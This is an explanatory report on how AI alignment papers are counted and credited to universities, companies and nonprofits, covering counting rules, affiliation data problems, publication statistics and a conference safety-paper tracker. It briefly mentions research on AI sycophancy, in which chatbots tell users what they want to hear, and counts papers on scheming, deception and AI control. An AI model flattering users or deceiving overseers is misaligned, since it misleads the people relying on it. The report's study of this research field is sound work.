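# Universities, industry labs and the authorship of AI alignment research

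## How a paper is counted as alignment research and credited to a university or a company

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Researchers publish on it from universities, companies that develop AI, and a few nonprofits, government institutes and training programmes. Nobody keeps an official register of the field, so anyone who wants to know which of these groups does most of the work has to collect papers, decide which concern alignment, and assign each to an institution.

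Whether universities or companies write most alignment papers matters to people deciding where to add effort. If a philanthropic foundation pays for a study that a university group would have carried out anyway on its ordinary grants, the foundation has changed little, however good the study is. The same goes for a researcher who picks a topic that others would have studied anyway. If companies write most of the papers, the foundation has to consider what companies would do without its money. A company has commercial reasons to make its models follow instructions, but weaker reasons to work on problems that don't affect its products or to publish what it learns.

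### Four areas of research

A paper is alignment-relevant if its results could help make AI systems behave as intended, whatever its authors' motives. Many such papers come from four areas.

Interpretability researchers examine a trained model's internals to explain what it computes. Engineers design how a neural network learns but don't specify what it learns, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as understanding what models learn and why they behave as they do, rather than only observing their outputs.

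Preference learning means training a model on judgements of which output is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, then train the first model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They can also replace or supplement the human judges with an AI that applies a written list of principles. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this variant as promising for harder tasks and larger amounts of data.

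Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that the supervisor cannot easily check. For example, few people can tell whether a ten-thousand-line program contains a flaw. One approach is to train another model to point out suspected flaws, which a person then confirms or dismisses.

Evaluation covers tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, including whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

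### Universities, companies and everyone else

An industry lab is a company's research group. The "leading labs" are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which develop Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. A third sector falls outside the simple split between universities and companies. It includes nonprofits, government institutes, independent researchers and fellowship programmes such as MATS, where junior researchers spend a few months on safety research under a mentor who often works at a lab. The title page of the survey by Barez and colleagues lists two nonprofits, EleutherAI and LawZero, among the universities and companies.

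Studies of AI publishing classify nonprofits in incompatible ways. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) counts nonprofit researchers as academics. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) groups universities, research institutes and nonprofits as "non-industry". *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) keeps nonprofits separate but merges government institutes with academia, on the grounds that both tend to serve the general public. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) had a language model use authors' email addresses when it could not identify an institution from the affiliation text. An address ending in .gov pointed to academia and one ending in .ai or .io to industry, while .org was ambiguous, so a nonprofit's choice of web domain can determine the sector it is assigned to.

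Safety foundations fund nonprofits and fellowship programmes, among other things. If papers from these groups are counted as academic, the foundation in the example above will mistake some of the work it funded for work that universities would have done without its money.

Affiliation also doesn't reliably show who funded a paper. Academics may receive industry funding, so *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* treats its count of industry papers as a lower bound on industry's presence.

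### Counting rules

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has no shortage of ways to share out credit. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018*, found 32 of them, and remarks that many studies never justify the one they use. Three are enough for most of the literature on AI:

- Under a lead count, a paper goes only to the institution that led it, often the first author's.
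- Under an any-affiliation count, every institution with at least one author on the paper gets full credit for it.
- Under a fractional count, institutions divide the paper in proportion to their authors. They can divide its citations in the same way.

The following three papers are invented examples. Paper A has 1,000 citations and ten authors, all at a lab. Paper B has 50 citations, one lab author and four university authors, including the first author. Paper C has 10 citations and two university authors. Industry's credit for these papers is as follows.

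| Rule | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Industry total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead count | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 papers | 33% |
| Fractional count | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 of 3 papers | 40% |
| Any-affiliation count | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 papers | 67% |
| Fractional citations | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 1,010 of 1,060 citations | 95% |

Papers A and C each belong wholly to one sector, so only Paper B has to be divided. One of its five authors works at a lab, so the lab gets 1/5 = 0.2 of the paper and 0.2 × 50 = 10 of its citations. Industry's fractional total is therefore 1 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.2 papers, and its citation total is 1,000 + 10 + 0 = 1,010. Industry leads a third of these papers and receives 95% of their citations.

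Under the any-affiliation method, industry and universities each have a 67% share because each appears on two of the three papers. The two shares add up to 133%, so subtracting the industry share from 100% does not give the university share. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) records totals above 100% as a frequent criticism of the method.

Bibliometricians distinguish participation in a paper, which is a matter of yes or no, from contribution to it, a distinction stated recently in *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (2025). An any-affiliation count measures participation, so it suits someone who wants to know how much of the field's research a lab's staff took part in. A fractional count comes closer to showing where the labour came from. A lead count is probably the nearest to showing who chose the research question, but it depends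 on name order. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, point out that the assumption behind first-author counting fails in fields that list authors alphabetically. Name order can also mislead in machine learning, where the senior researcher who conceived a project is often listed last and several people may share first place.

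Fractional counting can divide credit for a paper by organisation or by author. Waltman and van Eck imagine a paper with nine authors at one organisation and one at another. Dividing by organisation gives each organisation half the paper, while dividing by author gives them 0.9 and 0.1, which they think usually reflects the real contributions better. If paper B's four university authors share an employer, dividing by organisation gives the lab half of that paper, and industry's share rises from 40% to 1.5/3 = 50%.

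Some researchers prefer to put papers with both university and company authors in a separate, mixed category. Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, observe that studies of company influence have typically assigned a paper to a company if at least one author worked there, or classified it by its first author. They object that the one-author rule groups papers written entirely inside a company with papers by academics, one of whom also holds a company post. Classifying by first author hides the computing power and data that a company co-author can bring. With a mixed category, each of the three invented papers falls into a different group. This describes them most accurately, but it yields no single number for industry's share.

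Citations need separate handling because a few papers collect most of them. If paper A had 50 citations instead of 1,000, industry's share of citations would drop from 95% to 55% (60 of 110), even though the papers would be the same. Older papers have also had longer to gather citations. And researchers cite a paper as readily for a convenient training method as for its contribution to safety.

### Where the data go wrong

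All of this depends on knowing where each author worked, and authors often work in two places. Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson (2019), in *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia*, studied journal articles from 40 countries and found that almost one in three articles in 2019 had at least one author with more than one affiliation. About 60% of these pairings joined two academic institutions and so don't affect the split between sectors, but the others can affect it considerably. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, the first author lists both the University of Oxford and Martian, a company, so a count by lead author could credit the survey to either sector. One of the co-authors lists MIT and Anthropic.

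Studies differ in how they credit authors with two employers. Waltman and van Eck split the author's portion of the paper between the two. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, gave each author one institution, choosing from the companies and universities they were comparing where possible and otherwise using the first affiliation listed. Their rule doesn't settle how to credit an author at both MIT and Anthropic, since both are on their list. In the invented example, suppose paper B's first author also holds a post at the lab. Splitting that author's fifth of the paper between the two employers raises industry's fractional share from 40% to 43%, and giving the whole fifth to the lab raises it to 47%. If the lead-author count credits the paper to the lab, industry's share by that measure doubles from 33% to 67%.

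People also change jobs between doing the work and publishing it. Under Cambridge University Press' *Author affiliations*, authors list the institution where they conducted the research, or one that supported or approved it. Those who have since moved may add their new employer, though preferably in the acknowledgements. Guidance from the University of Edinburgh (2025) likewise ties the affiliation to the place of the research and puts the new employer in a footnote. An author who adds the new employer looks the same in the data as someone with two jobs. Publishers' rules don't cover preprints, which authors post themselves before any review.

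People who compile the data can also depart from the convention. Under the annotation instructions in *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), annotators check whether a person is "presently affiliated with a company", so a doctoral student who wrote a paper at a university and then joined a lab would count as a company researcher. If more people move from universities to labs than the other way, this shifts credit for earlier university work to industry.

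Papers from fellowship programmes can be hard to credit to a university or a company. A fellow may list a university, the programme or no affiliation, even when a lab employee proposed and supervised the project.

Many counts draw on OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work in which many affiliations are missing and some are wrong. A review of the database by Borrego and Urbano (2025), titled *OpenAlex*, cites an estimate that more than 60% of its records lack some or all institutional information, most often for older publications and for the social sciences and humanities. In a check on one French engineering school, 24% of the documents under the school's name belonged to other institutions.

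OpenAlex's affiliation data is better for recent articles in good journals. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, compared OpenAlex with Scopus, a commercial database, for 200 German institutions. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between papers and institutions, but it ranked the institutions in nearly the same order. It may therefore be adequate for comparing universities but not for absolute counts.

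AI research appears largely as preprints, where the gaps are wider. For 2025, Maganur and Kejriwal collected 44,832 preprints from arXiv's AI category and could not assign 16,462 of them, or 37%, to any sector. Dropping these papers is safe only if they resemble the rest. Maganur and Kejriwal read a random 50 of them by hand and found that 62% came from academia alone and 30% were mixed, which leaves 8% for companies alone. With a sample of 50, the 62% and 30% could each be off by about 13 points in either direction. There are also errors in how a language model sorted the remaining papers, since its labels matched those of human readers on 93 of 100 test papers.

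Some gaps in database coverage affect one institution far more than others. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic, a leading lab, in OpenAlex and had to gather them from the company's website.

Anthropic's count depends partly on which formats are included. Labs publish some research only as blog posts, and they report many of their evaluations in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. A count of conference papers omits both. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from Anthropic and OpenAI but left out system cards, product promotions and posts that merely repeated a paper. Leaving out system cards excludes much of the labs' testing, while counting a short post as equal to a full paper overstates the output of anyone who writes many posts. Nonprofits and independent researchers also post informally, so a count of papers alone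 misses some of their work too.

Deciding what counts as safety involves the most discretion. Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment" and "interpretability", but also "privacy", "bias" and "testing". They then used a language model to screen the matching papers, which removed about two-thirds of them. Their definition includes harms that arise once a product is in use, which a count of technical alignment work would exclude. If universities write more about bias and labs more about training methods, a broader definition raises the universities' share.

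Preference learning shows why any definition of alignment research will be disputed. RLHF can steer a model away from harmful answers, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that training for helpfulness also makes a raw model more usable. A paper on getting chatbots to follow instructions could therefore be counted as either alignment research or product development. Interpretability raises a similar problem, because Barez and colleagues trace it back to work on neural networks in the 1980s and early 1990s, whose authors were not writing about AI safety. That work counts as alignment research if papers are judged by their results rather than their authors' motives.

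### Share and volume

A sector's share of the papers can fall while its output grows. For example, a field might publish 100 papers in one year, 80 of them from universities, and 400 papers a few years later, 240 of them from universities. The universities' output would have tripled while their share fell from 80% to 60%. Industry and the third sector together would have gone from 20 papers to 160, an eightfold rise, but would still publish fewer papers than the universities.

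Lovakov and Sterligov note that OpenAlex generally records the earliest year in which a paper appeared, whereas Scopus uses the year of the formal journal issue, so the same article can fall on either side of a cut-off year. In a fast-growing field, moving papers by a year can change the apparent growth rate even if no sector's share changes.

A foundation that wants to know how much work on a problem will exist without its money should first check how many of the 240 papers address that problem. The fall from 80% to 60% is more relevant to who sets the field's agenda.

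## Universities and companies in AI research as a whole

To tell whether companies' share of alignment papers is unusual, we need a baseline from AI research as a whole, preferably counted by the same rule. For example, if a third of alignment papers had an author at a company, that share would be unusual compared with a tenth of all AI papers, but ordinary if the overall figure were also about a third.

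### Papers and models

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about the field. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to academia, 12.4% to government institutions, 11.5% to industry and 4.6% to nonprofits. These shares are based on about 258,000 English-language publications from OpenAlex, minus those whose authors have no known affiliation. Since the shares across all categories add up to 100%, a publication can't have been counted in full under every sector its authors belong to. Industry's share was higher in the United States, at about a quarter.

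In 2025, companies working alone made 87 of 95 notable AI models, or 91.6%. Universities made one alone and five with companies. The research group Epoch AI chooses these models by hand, for reasons such as state-of-the-art results, historical significance or high citation rates, so the list covers only prominent systems.

Stanford HAI also identifies the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Companies working alone wrote 17 of the 2021 papers and 19 of the 2022 papers, but only six of the 2024 papers. These figures exclude papers that companies wrote with other kinds of institutions, which are counted separately. Google had an author on seven of the 2024 papers, more than the six that companies wrote alone.

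These figures are consistent because a paper and a notable model need very different resources. A small university group can write a paper by testing someone else's model or applying a standard method to new data. Training a notable model takes far more computing power, and industry's models use the most. There were also only 95 notable models. If each had its own paper, those papers would make up less than 0.04% of a year's publications, so companies' share of the literature would barely change even if they made all of the models.

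Companies can also make more of the leading models while writing fewer of the most-cited papers. A company that releases a model without explaining how it was built leaves other researchers with less to cite. In 2025, 80 of the 95 notable models were released without training code and only four had open-source training code. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size. Secrecy is one possible reason for the drop from 19 papers to six. Another is that company researchers may have written more of their best-known papers with university colleagues, which would move those papers into the mixed category. The 2024 list may also change as citations come in.

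Companies overtook universities in building state-of-the-art AI models during the 2010s. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) covers 173 such models and AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Universities still made most of the models around 2012, but in 2022 industry teams made 25 and academic teams made two. Academic teams wrote most of the conference papers. Company papers published in 2015 were 74% more likely than academic ones to be among the most-cited 10% five years later. Academic papers scored higher on novelty, measured by how unusual a combination of earlier work each paper cites, though this is only a rough sign of an original idea.

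Universities write most of the papers even in one of the most expensive areas of AI research, foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers to 611 academic institutions (74%), 1,425 to 163 companies (22%) and 239 to others. Google and Microsoft each produced more of these papers than any university, but the average company wrote only slightly more than the average academic institution, at 8.7 papers compared with 7.9.

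### Preprints since 2021

The AI Index's publication figures stop at 2024 and cover mostly journal articles. Maganur and Kejriwal provide more recent data from preprints. They collected the records of about 127,000 papers posted in arXiv's AI category from 2021 to 2025, and looked up the authors' affiliations in OpenAlex or, if that failed, in the web version of the paper. A language model then labelled each paper as academic, industry, mixed or unknown.

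They divided each year's unknown papers in the same proportions as the 50 they had read by hand from that year. For 2025, this adds 62% of the unknown papers, or 10,206, to the 18,335 the model had labelled academic, for a total of 28,541. The adjusted counts and each category's share of the year's papers are as follows.

| Year | Academic only | Industry only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8,056 (64.4%) | 1,131 (9.0%) | 3,332 (26.6%) |
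| 2022 | 9,553 (64.5%) | 1,266 (8.6%) | 3,985 (26.9%) |
| 2023 | 14,885 (68.1%) | 1,592 (7.3%) | 5,370 (24.6%) |
| 2024 | 21,442 (64.9%) | 3,263 (9.9%) | 8,356 (25.3%) |
| 2025 | 28,541 (63.7%) | 3,911 (8.7%) | 12,380 (27.6%) |

Every category grew about three and a half times, so the shares barely changed. The higher academic share in 2023 is probably noise from the hand check, since 82% of that year's 50 papers were academic, compared with 62% to 72% in the other years.

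The adjustment rests on only 50 papers, so the mixed share for 2025 could be off by about five percentage points in either direction. Among the papers that the language model could label, the mixed share fell from 29.7% in 2021 to 26.2% in 2025. After the adjustment, it instead rises by a point over the same period. These data rule out a large change since 2021, but not a change of a few points.

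Industry's share of these preprints depends heavily on how papers are counted. Of the 2025 papers, 9% had only company authors and 36% had at least one. A fractional count would fall in between. If half of a typical mixed paper's authors were from companies, industry's fractional share would be about 23%, and if a quarter were, about 16%. The 36% is the right comparison for a count of alignment papers with at least one company author.

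In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They found that the share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. The conferences together grew tenfold over the decade, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers with industry authors.

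*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) found a similar peak at two of these conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, where the share of mixed papers rose from about 2018 until 2020 or 2021 and then fell. From 2010 to 2023, 1,919 of 20,549 papers (9%) were mixed, a far smaller share than among preprints. Universities led most of the mixed papers. The companies involved were mostly not the leading labs. Microsoft Research Asia had 612 mixed papers and Alibaba had 544, while Google had 57.

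Funding followed the same course. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers at top AI conferences rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. The study suggests that companies are moving from conferences to cheaper and faster ways of publishing. Preprints are one of these, which may be why industry's share held steady on arXiv while it fell at conferences.

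### The collaboration index

Mixed papers make up about a quarter of the preprints. It is hard to say whether that is a lot, because larger teams are more likely to include both sectors by chance, and the average team grew from 4.4 authors in 2021 to 5.5 in 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal try to correct for team size with their Normalized Collaboration Index, which compares the actual share of mixed papers with the share expected if authors teamed up at random.

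Let *a* be the share of all authors who are academics and *c* the share who work for companies. The chance that a randomly assembled team of *k* authors includes both is

P(k) = 1 − [(1 − a)^k + (1 − c)^k − (1 − a − c)^k]

The first term in the square brackets is the chance that the team has no academic, and the second is the chance that it has nobody from a company. The third is the chance that it has neither, which the first two terms would otherwise count twice. If every author belongs to one sector or the other, the third term is zero. The average of P(k) over a month's papers is the expected share of mixed papers. The index is the observed share divided by the expected share.

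For example, if 80% of a field's authors are academics and every paper has five authors, a random team is all-academic with probability 0.8^5 = 0.328 and all-company with probability 0.2^5 = 0.0003. The other 67% of random teams would be mixed. If only 20% of papers are actually mixed, the index is 0.20 / 0.67, or about 0.30.

Maganur and Kejriwal found that the index was between roughly 0.23 and 0.37 in most months. This version counts papers with unknown affiliations as not mixed, which lowers the index. After they reassigned those papers, it ranged from about 0.33 to 0.47. They excluded December 2025 because the data were incomplete. They conclude that there is a lasting institutional divide and suggest that the boom in generative AI may be reinforcing it.

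Random mixing is a poor baseline for that conclusion, because researchers mostly write with people they work with. If universities were divided into two equal groups by the first letter of their names, random mixing would predict that 94% of five-author papers include both groups (1 − 2 × 0.5^5). But if half of those papers had all five authors at the same university, at most 50% could include both groups, and the index could not exceed 0.53, even if researchers chose their collaborators without regard to the two groups.

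A more realistic baseline would treat a paper as the work of one or two research groups instead of five unconnected people. If the academic share stays at 80%, two groups paired at random belong to different sectors 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If half of papers come from one group and half from such a pair, the expected share of mixed papers is 16%. An observed 20% would then give an index of 1.25, which means more collaboration than chance predicts. Whether the data show a divide between the sectors therefore depends on what the baseline assumes about teams.

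The index also depends on what share of authors on mixed papers work for companies. Maganur and Kejriwal assume half, which, combined with the team sizes they report, implies that about 72% of all authors are academics. If the true share were a quarter, about 80% would be academics. In the five-author example, reducing the academic share from 80% to 72% lowers the index from 0.30 to 0.25.

The trend in the index is also hard to interpret, because the expected share of mixed papers depends on team size. At an 80% academic share, random mixing predicts that 59% of four-author papers and 74% of six-author papers are mixed. If teams grow because professors add more of their own students, the expected share rises and the index falls, even though nobody has gained a new opportunity to work across sectors. The index was in fact fairly stable. It was already low in 2021, before ChatGPT's release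 in late 2022, so the generative AI boom can't have created the gap.

The index is more useful for comparing subfields. Its median was 0.29 in computational linguistics, 0.27 in machine learning and 0.21 in human-computer interaction, and only the last showed a rising trend.

### Researchers who moved to companies

Companies appear much more prominent in AI research in studies of careers than in studies of papers. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, traced 60,701 AI researchers through the affiliations on their publications. About 8% had moved from academia to industry, and 3% had been in industry throughout. More people moved from universities to companies than the other way, and the net flow was growing. Companies drew especially from elite universities, and a quarter of researchers' moves from the five top-ranked institutions were into industry.

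Researchers who moved from academia to industry were already the most cited group on average. Compared with similar researchers who stayed in academia, they gained influence at first, but the gain shrank the longer they spent in industry. Jurowetzki and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge becomes more private when researchers leave universities.

Career histories built from papers lose track of researchers who join a company and stop publishing, but employment records still include them. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes a study that linked publication records to US Census Bureau employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Companies accounted for only about a quarter of American AI publications in 2024. The years and definitions differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much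 of what company researchers do never becomes a paper. A foundation that judges companies' research effort from publications will probably underestimate it.

Until recently, a growing share of new AI PhDs also went to industry. Stanford HAI reported in an earlier AI Index that 40.9% went to industry and 41.6% to academia in 2011. By 2021, 65.4% went to industry and 28.2% to academia. Boston (2026), in *AI in Academia*, quotes newer figures from the 2026 edition, which show industry's share peaking at 77% in 2022 and falling to 62.75% in 2024.

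Companies hired about as many new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities in 2024 as in 2022, even though their share of graduates fell. Those universities produced 22% more new AI PhDs in 2024 than in 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and academia absorbed the whole increase. For every 100 graduates in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and companies hired 62.75% of them, or about 77.

### The broadest count of safety research

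None of these figures separates safety from the rest of AI. The broadest attempt to separate them comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Annual output roughly quadrupled over the period, but safety still made up about 2% of AI research. A later ETO post, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, updates the underlying data to cover 2019–2024. It reports more than 130,000 articles on large language models for those years but gives no new total for safety.

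The 45,000 articles cover much more than alignment. ETO defines AI safety as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal harmful side effects in real-world use. This includes alignment with human values, reward specification and explainability. It also includes robustness to corrupted or malicious inputs, bias and fairness, testing of deployed systems, user training and some human-computer interaction. An article on why a medical image classifier fails on scans from a new hospital would count. The prominent clusters in an earlier ETO release, *The state of global AI safety research*, included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

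The count leaves out some work that an alignment researcher would want to include. ETO normally excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. Unpublished company research is also missing. General improvements in accuracy don't qualify, so the count may miss some papers on training methods that later proved useful for alignment.

The articles that met the definition were identified with a machine learning classifier. ETO's *Documentation* explains that staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to develop and test it. When other researchers used the definition to label 256 of these articles independently, the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. In testing, 73% of the articles that the classifier marked as safety research were correctly marked, and it found 80% of the articles that met the definition. If the same rates held for the whole collection,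 about 33,000 of the 45,000 articles would be correct and about 8,000 others would be missing, so the true total would be about 41,000. The count of 45,000 would then be fairly close to the true total, although about a quarter of the articles in the set wouldn't belong there.

Google produced the most safety articles, followed by Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, an article counts toward an organization if any of its authors is affiliated with it. As with foundation models, one company can rank first even when universities produce a large majority of the papers, because university output is spread over hundreds of institutions. The ranking isn't very stable. In the earlier release, which covered 2017 to 2022, ETO named Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the largest producers, and Google came first only among highly cited articles.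 In the later release, Google leads overall, and Carnegie Mellon leads among highly cited articles.

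## Safety papers at three machine learning conferences and in a hand-picked list of 200

ETO counts work on biased hiring tools and unreliable medical software as safety research, so its totals are a poor guide to alignment research. Two other collections are better guides. One includes every safety paper at three large machine learning conferences, however obscure. The other is a list of 200 papers that a group of social scientists chose by hand as the field's canon.

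### Safety papers at the conferences

A public tracker released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading general conferences in machine learning. They accept 20% to 30% of submissions.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covers work on frontier models and misalignment, so much of what ETO counts as safety would fall into the truthfulness and ethics classes.

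| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold while the conferences as a whole grew about fourfold. The true growth is larger, because the 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year.

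Since safety papers are rare, even a small error rate could distort these numbers. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of the other papers as safety, that would add more than 500 false entries to a total of 2,328. The 2019 figures suggest the rate is lower. The model labelled only nine of that year's 2,701 papers as safety, so it can't have mislabelled more than 0.3% of them. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers in 2026 would be mistakes. The rate may have risen since 2019, because many more papers now concern language models and use the vocabulary of alignment, but it would have to have risen a great deal to explain the growth.

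The narrow definition probably explains some of the growth. Researchers were already publishing many papers in 2019 on inputs that fool image classifiers, and most of these must have fallen into another category. Similar work on chatbots is more likely to count as safety, so some of the increase may come from researchers who switched to language models but kept studying the same kind of problem.

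The tracker also divides the safety papers into 17 subjects.

| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Nine other subjects | 159 | 7% |

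Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, and red-teaming is the search for such inputs. Robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. A university group can do much of this work on an open-weight model with modest computing power.

Some subjects prominent in discussions of AI risk hardly appear. There are 34 papers on scheming and deception, nine on control (limiting the damage an AI could do even if it were misaligned) and five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result).

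Researchers often publish on these subjects outside the conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community that relies on preprints and on two online forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the frontier of AI. Adam Gleave of the nonprofit FAR.AI said that people have usually seen the big papers on social media before the conference. Safety researchers outside academia gave the AI professor David Krueger other reasons. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers.

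University students and professors need accepted papers for their careers, so a conference count favours universities. The tracker's developers acknowledge that their data leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and that these make up a large part of safety research.

### Who wrote the conference papers

To assign credit, the developers compiled a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. They searched for these names on the first page and in the acknowledgements of each safety paper, and a language model checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. The model then chose the organisation that appeared to have led the work. A company could be the lead only if its own authors led the paper, so one DeepMind co-author among university researchers did not make DeepMind the lead.

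MATS led the most papers by this count, with 48, followed by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When a paper is counted for every organization with which any of its authors is affiliated, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI has 74 and Anthropic has 51. DeepMind's staff thus took part in about two and a half times as many papers as they led.

The two counts rank the organisations differently, but OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have a small share under both. Their any-affiliation totals add up to 232 papers, or about 10% of the roughly 2,300 whose full text the developers could retrieve. The real number is lower if any paper has authors from two of the labs, but the developers also estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the maximum to about 11%. By the lead count, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has more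 papers than DeepMind, so the three labs together led at most 126 papers, or 5.5%.

The rules also favour MATS and Mila. The developers acknowledge that they were more lenient in naming a lead organisation when it wasn't a company. They therefore credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored, but did not credit DeepMind or Anthropic on that basis. The top three are only six papers apart, so their order is weak evidence of which did the most.

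About 600 of the 2,300 papers, or 26%, have a confirmed tie to an organisation or funder on the list. The totals imply that about a third of the papers from 2020 to 2025 had such a tie, so the fall to 16% in 2026 (150 of 954) is substantial. In 2019 five of the nine papers had one, but nine papers are too few for a meaningful percentage. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of papers with a tie rose from five to 150, while the number without one rose from four to 804.

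Philanthropic funding is similarly concentrated among a few funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The Long-Term Future Fund appears in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight.

The 804 papers cannot be assumed to be university work, because the list covers only selected organisations connected with safety. It may omit other companies, many of which publish in the area. ETO's *AI safety* page, which uses a broader definition, lists 326 articles from Microsoft between 2019 and 2024, 241 from IBM, 194 from Amazon, 162 from Tencent, 125 from Alibaba and 124 from Meta.

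AI preprints give a rough idea of how many company papers the list could miss. In 2025, 36% of them had at least one company author. If the same were true of the 954 safety papers from 2026, about 340 would have one, more than double the 150 with any listed tie. At least 190 of the 804 papers without a listed tie would then be company papers. Safety papers may differ from other AI papers in this respect, but the tracker's data can't rule out a gap of this size, so the 10% figure is an estimate for three labs, not for industry as a whole.

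### Papers from fellowship programmes

MATS's first place in the lead count depends on how the tracker treats fellowships. The tracker credits a paper to the programme that hosted the work, even if the programme's name appears only in the acknowledgements.

MATS is a nonprofit that pays fellows to do research for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, with a possible extension of six to twelve months. It also gives them housing and money for computing. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021 and have helped produce more than 220 papers. MATS says its mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and other organisations. Fellows apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda.

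Several organisations can reasonably claim the same paper. If a doctoral student spends a summer at MATS with a mentor from Anthropic, the mentor may propose the question, MATS pays for the student's time and computing, and the student may list a university on the title page. The tracker credits this paper to MATS. A count by the first author's affiliation credits it to the university, and a count by who chose the question would probably credit it to Anthropic.

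Some of MATS's 48 papers presumably came from streams led by employees of the leading labs. Crediting these papers to MATS is a fair record of who supported the work, but it understates the labs' influence on what junior researchers study.

Organisations' own publication lists create the opposite problem, since several organisations can each take full credit for the same paper. The work that MATS features as research by its fellows includes *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a study of chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. One of the 19 authors, Meg Tong, was a fellow, and most of the others worked at Anthropic. A fractional count would give MATS about 5% of the credit.

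The 48 papers are also less than a quarter of the total MATS reports. The rest either had another lead organisation or appeared elsewhere. For example, Nina Panickssery wrote *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* through a fellowship with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. The paper won an award at ACL, a language processing conference that the tracker doesn't cover.

### A network of 200 hand-picked papers

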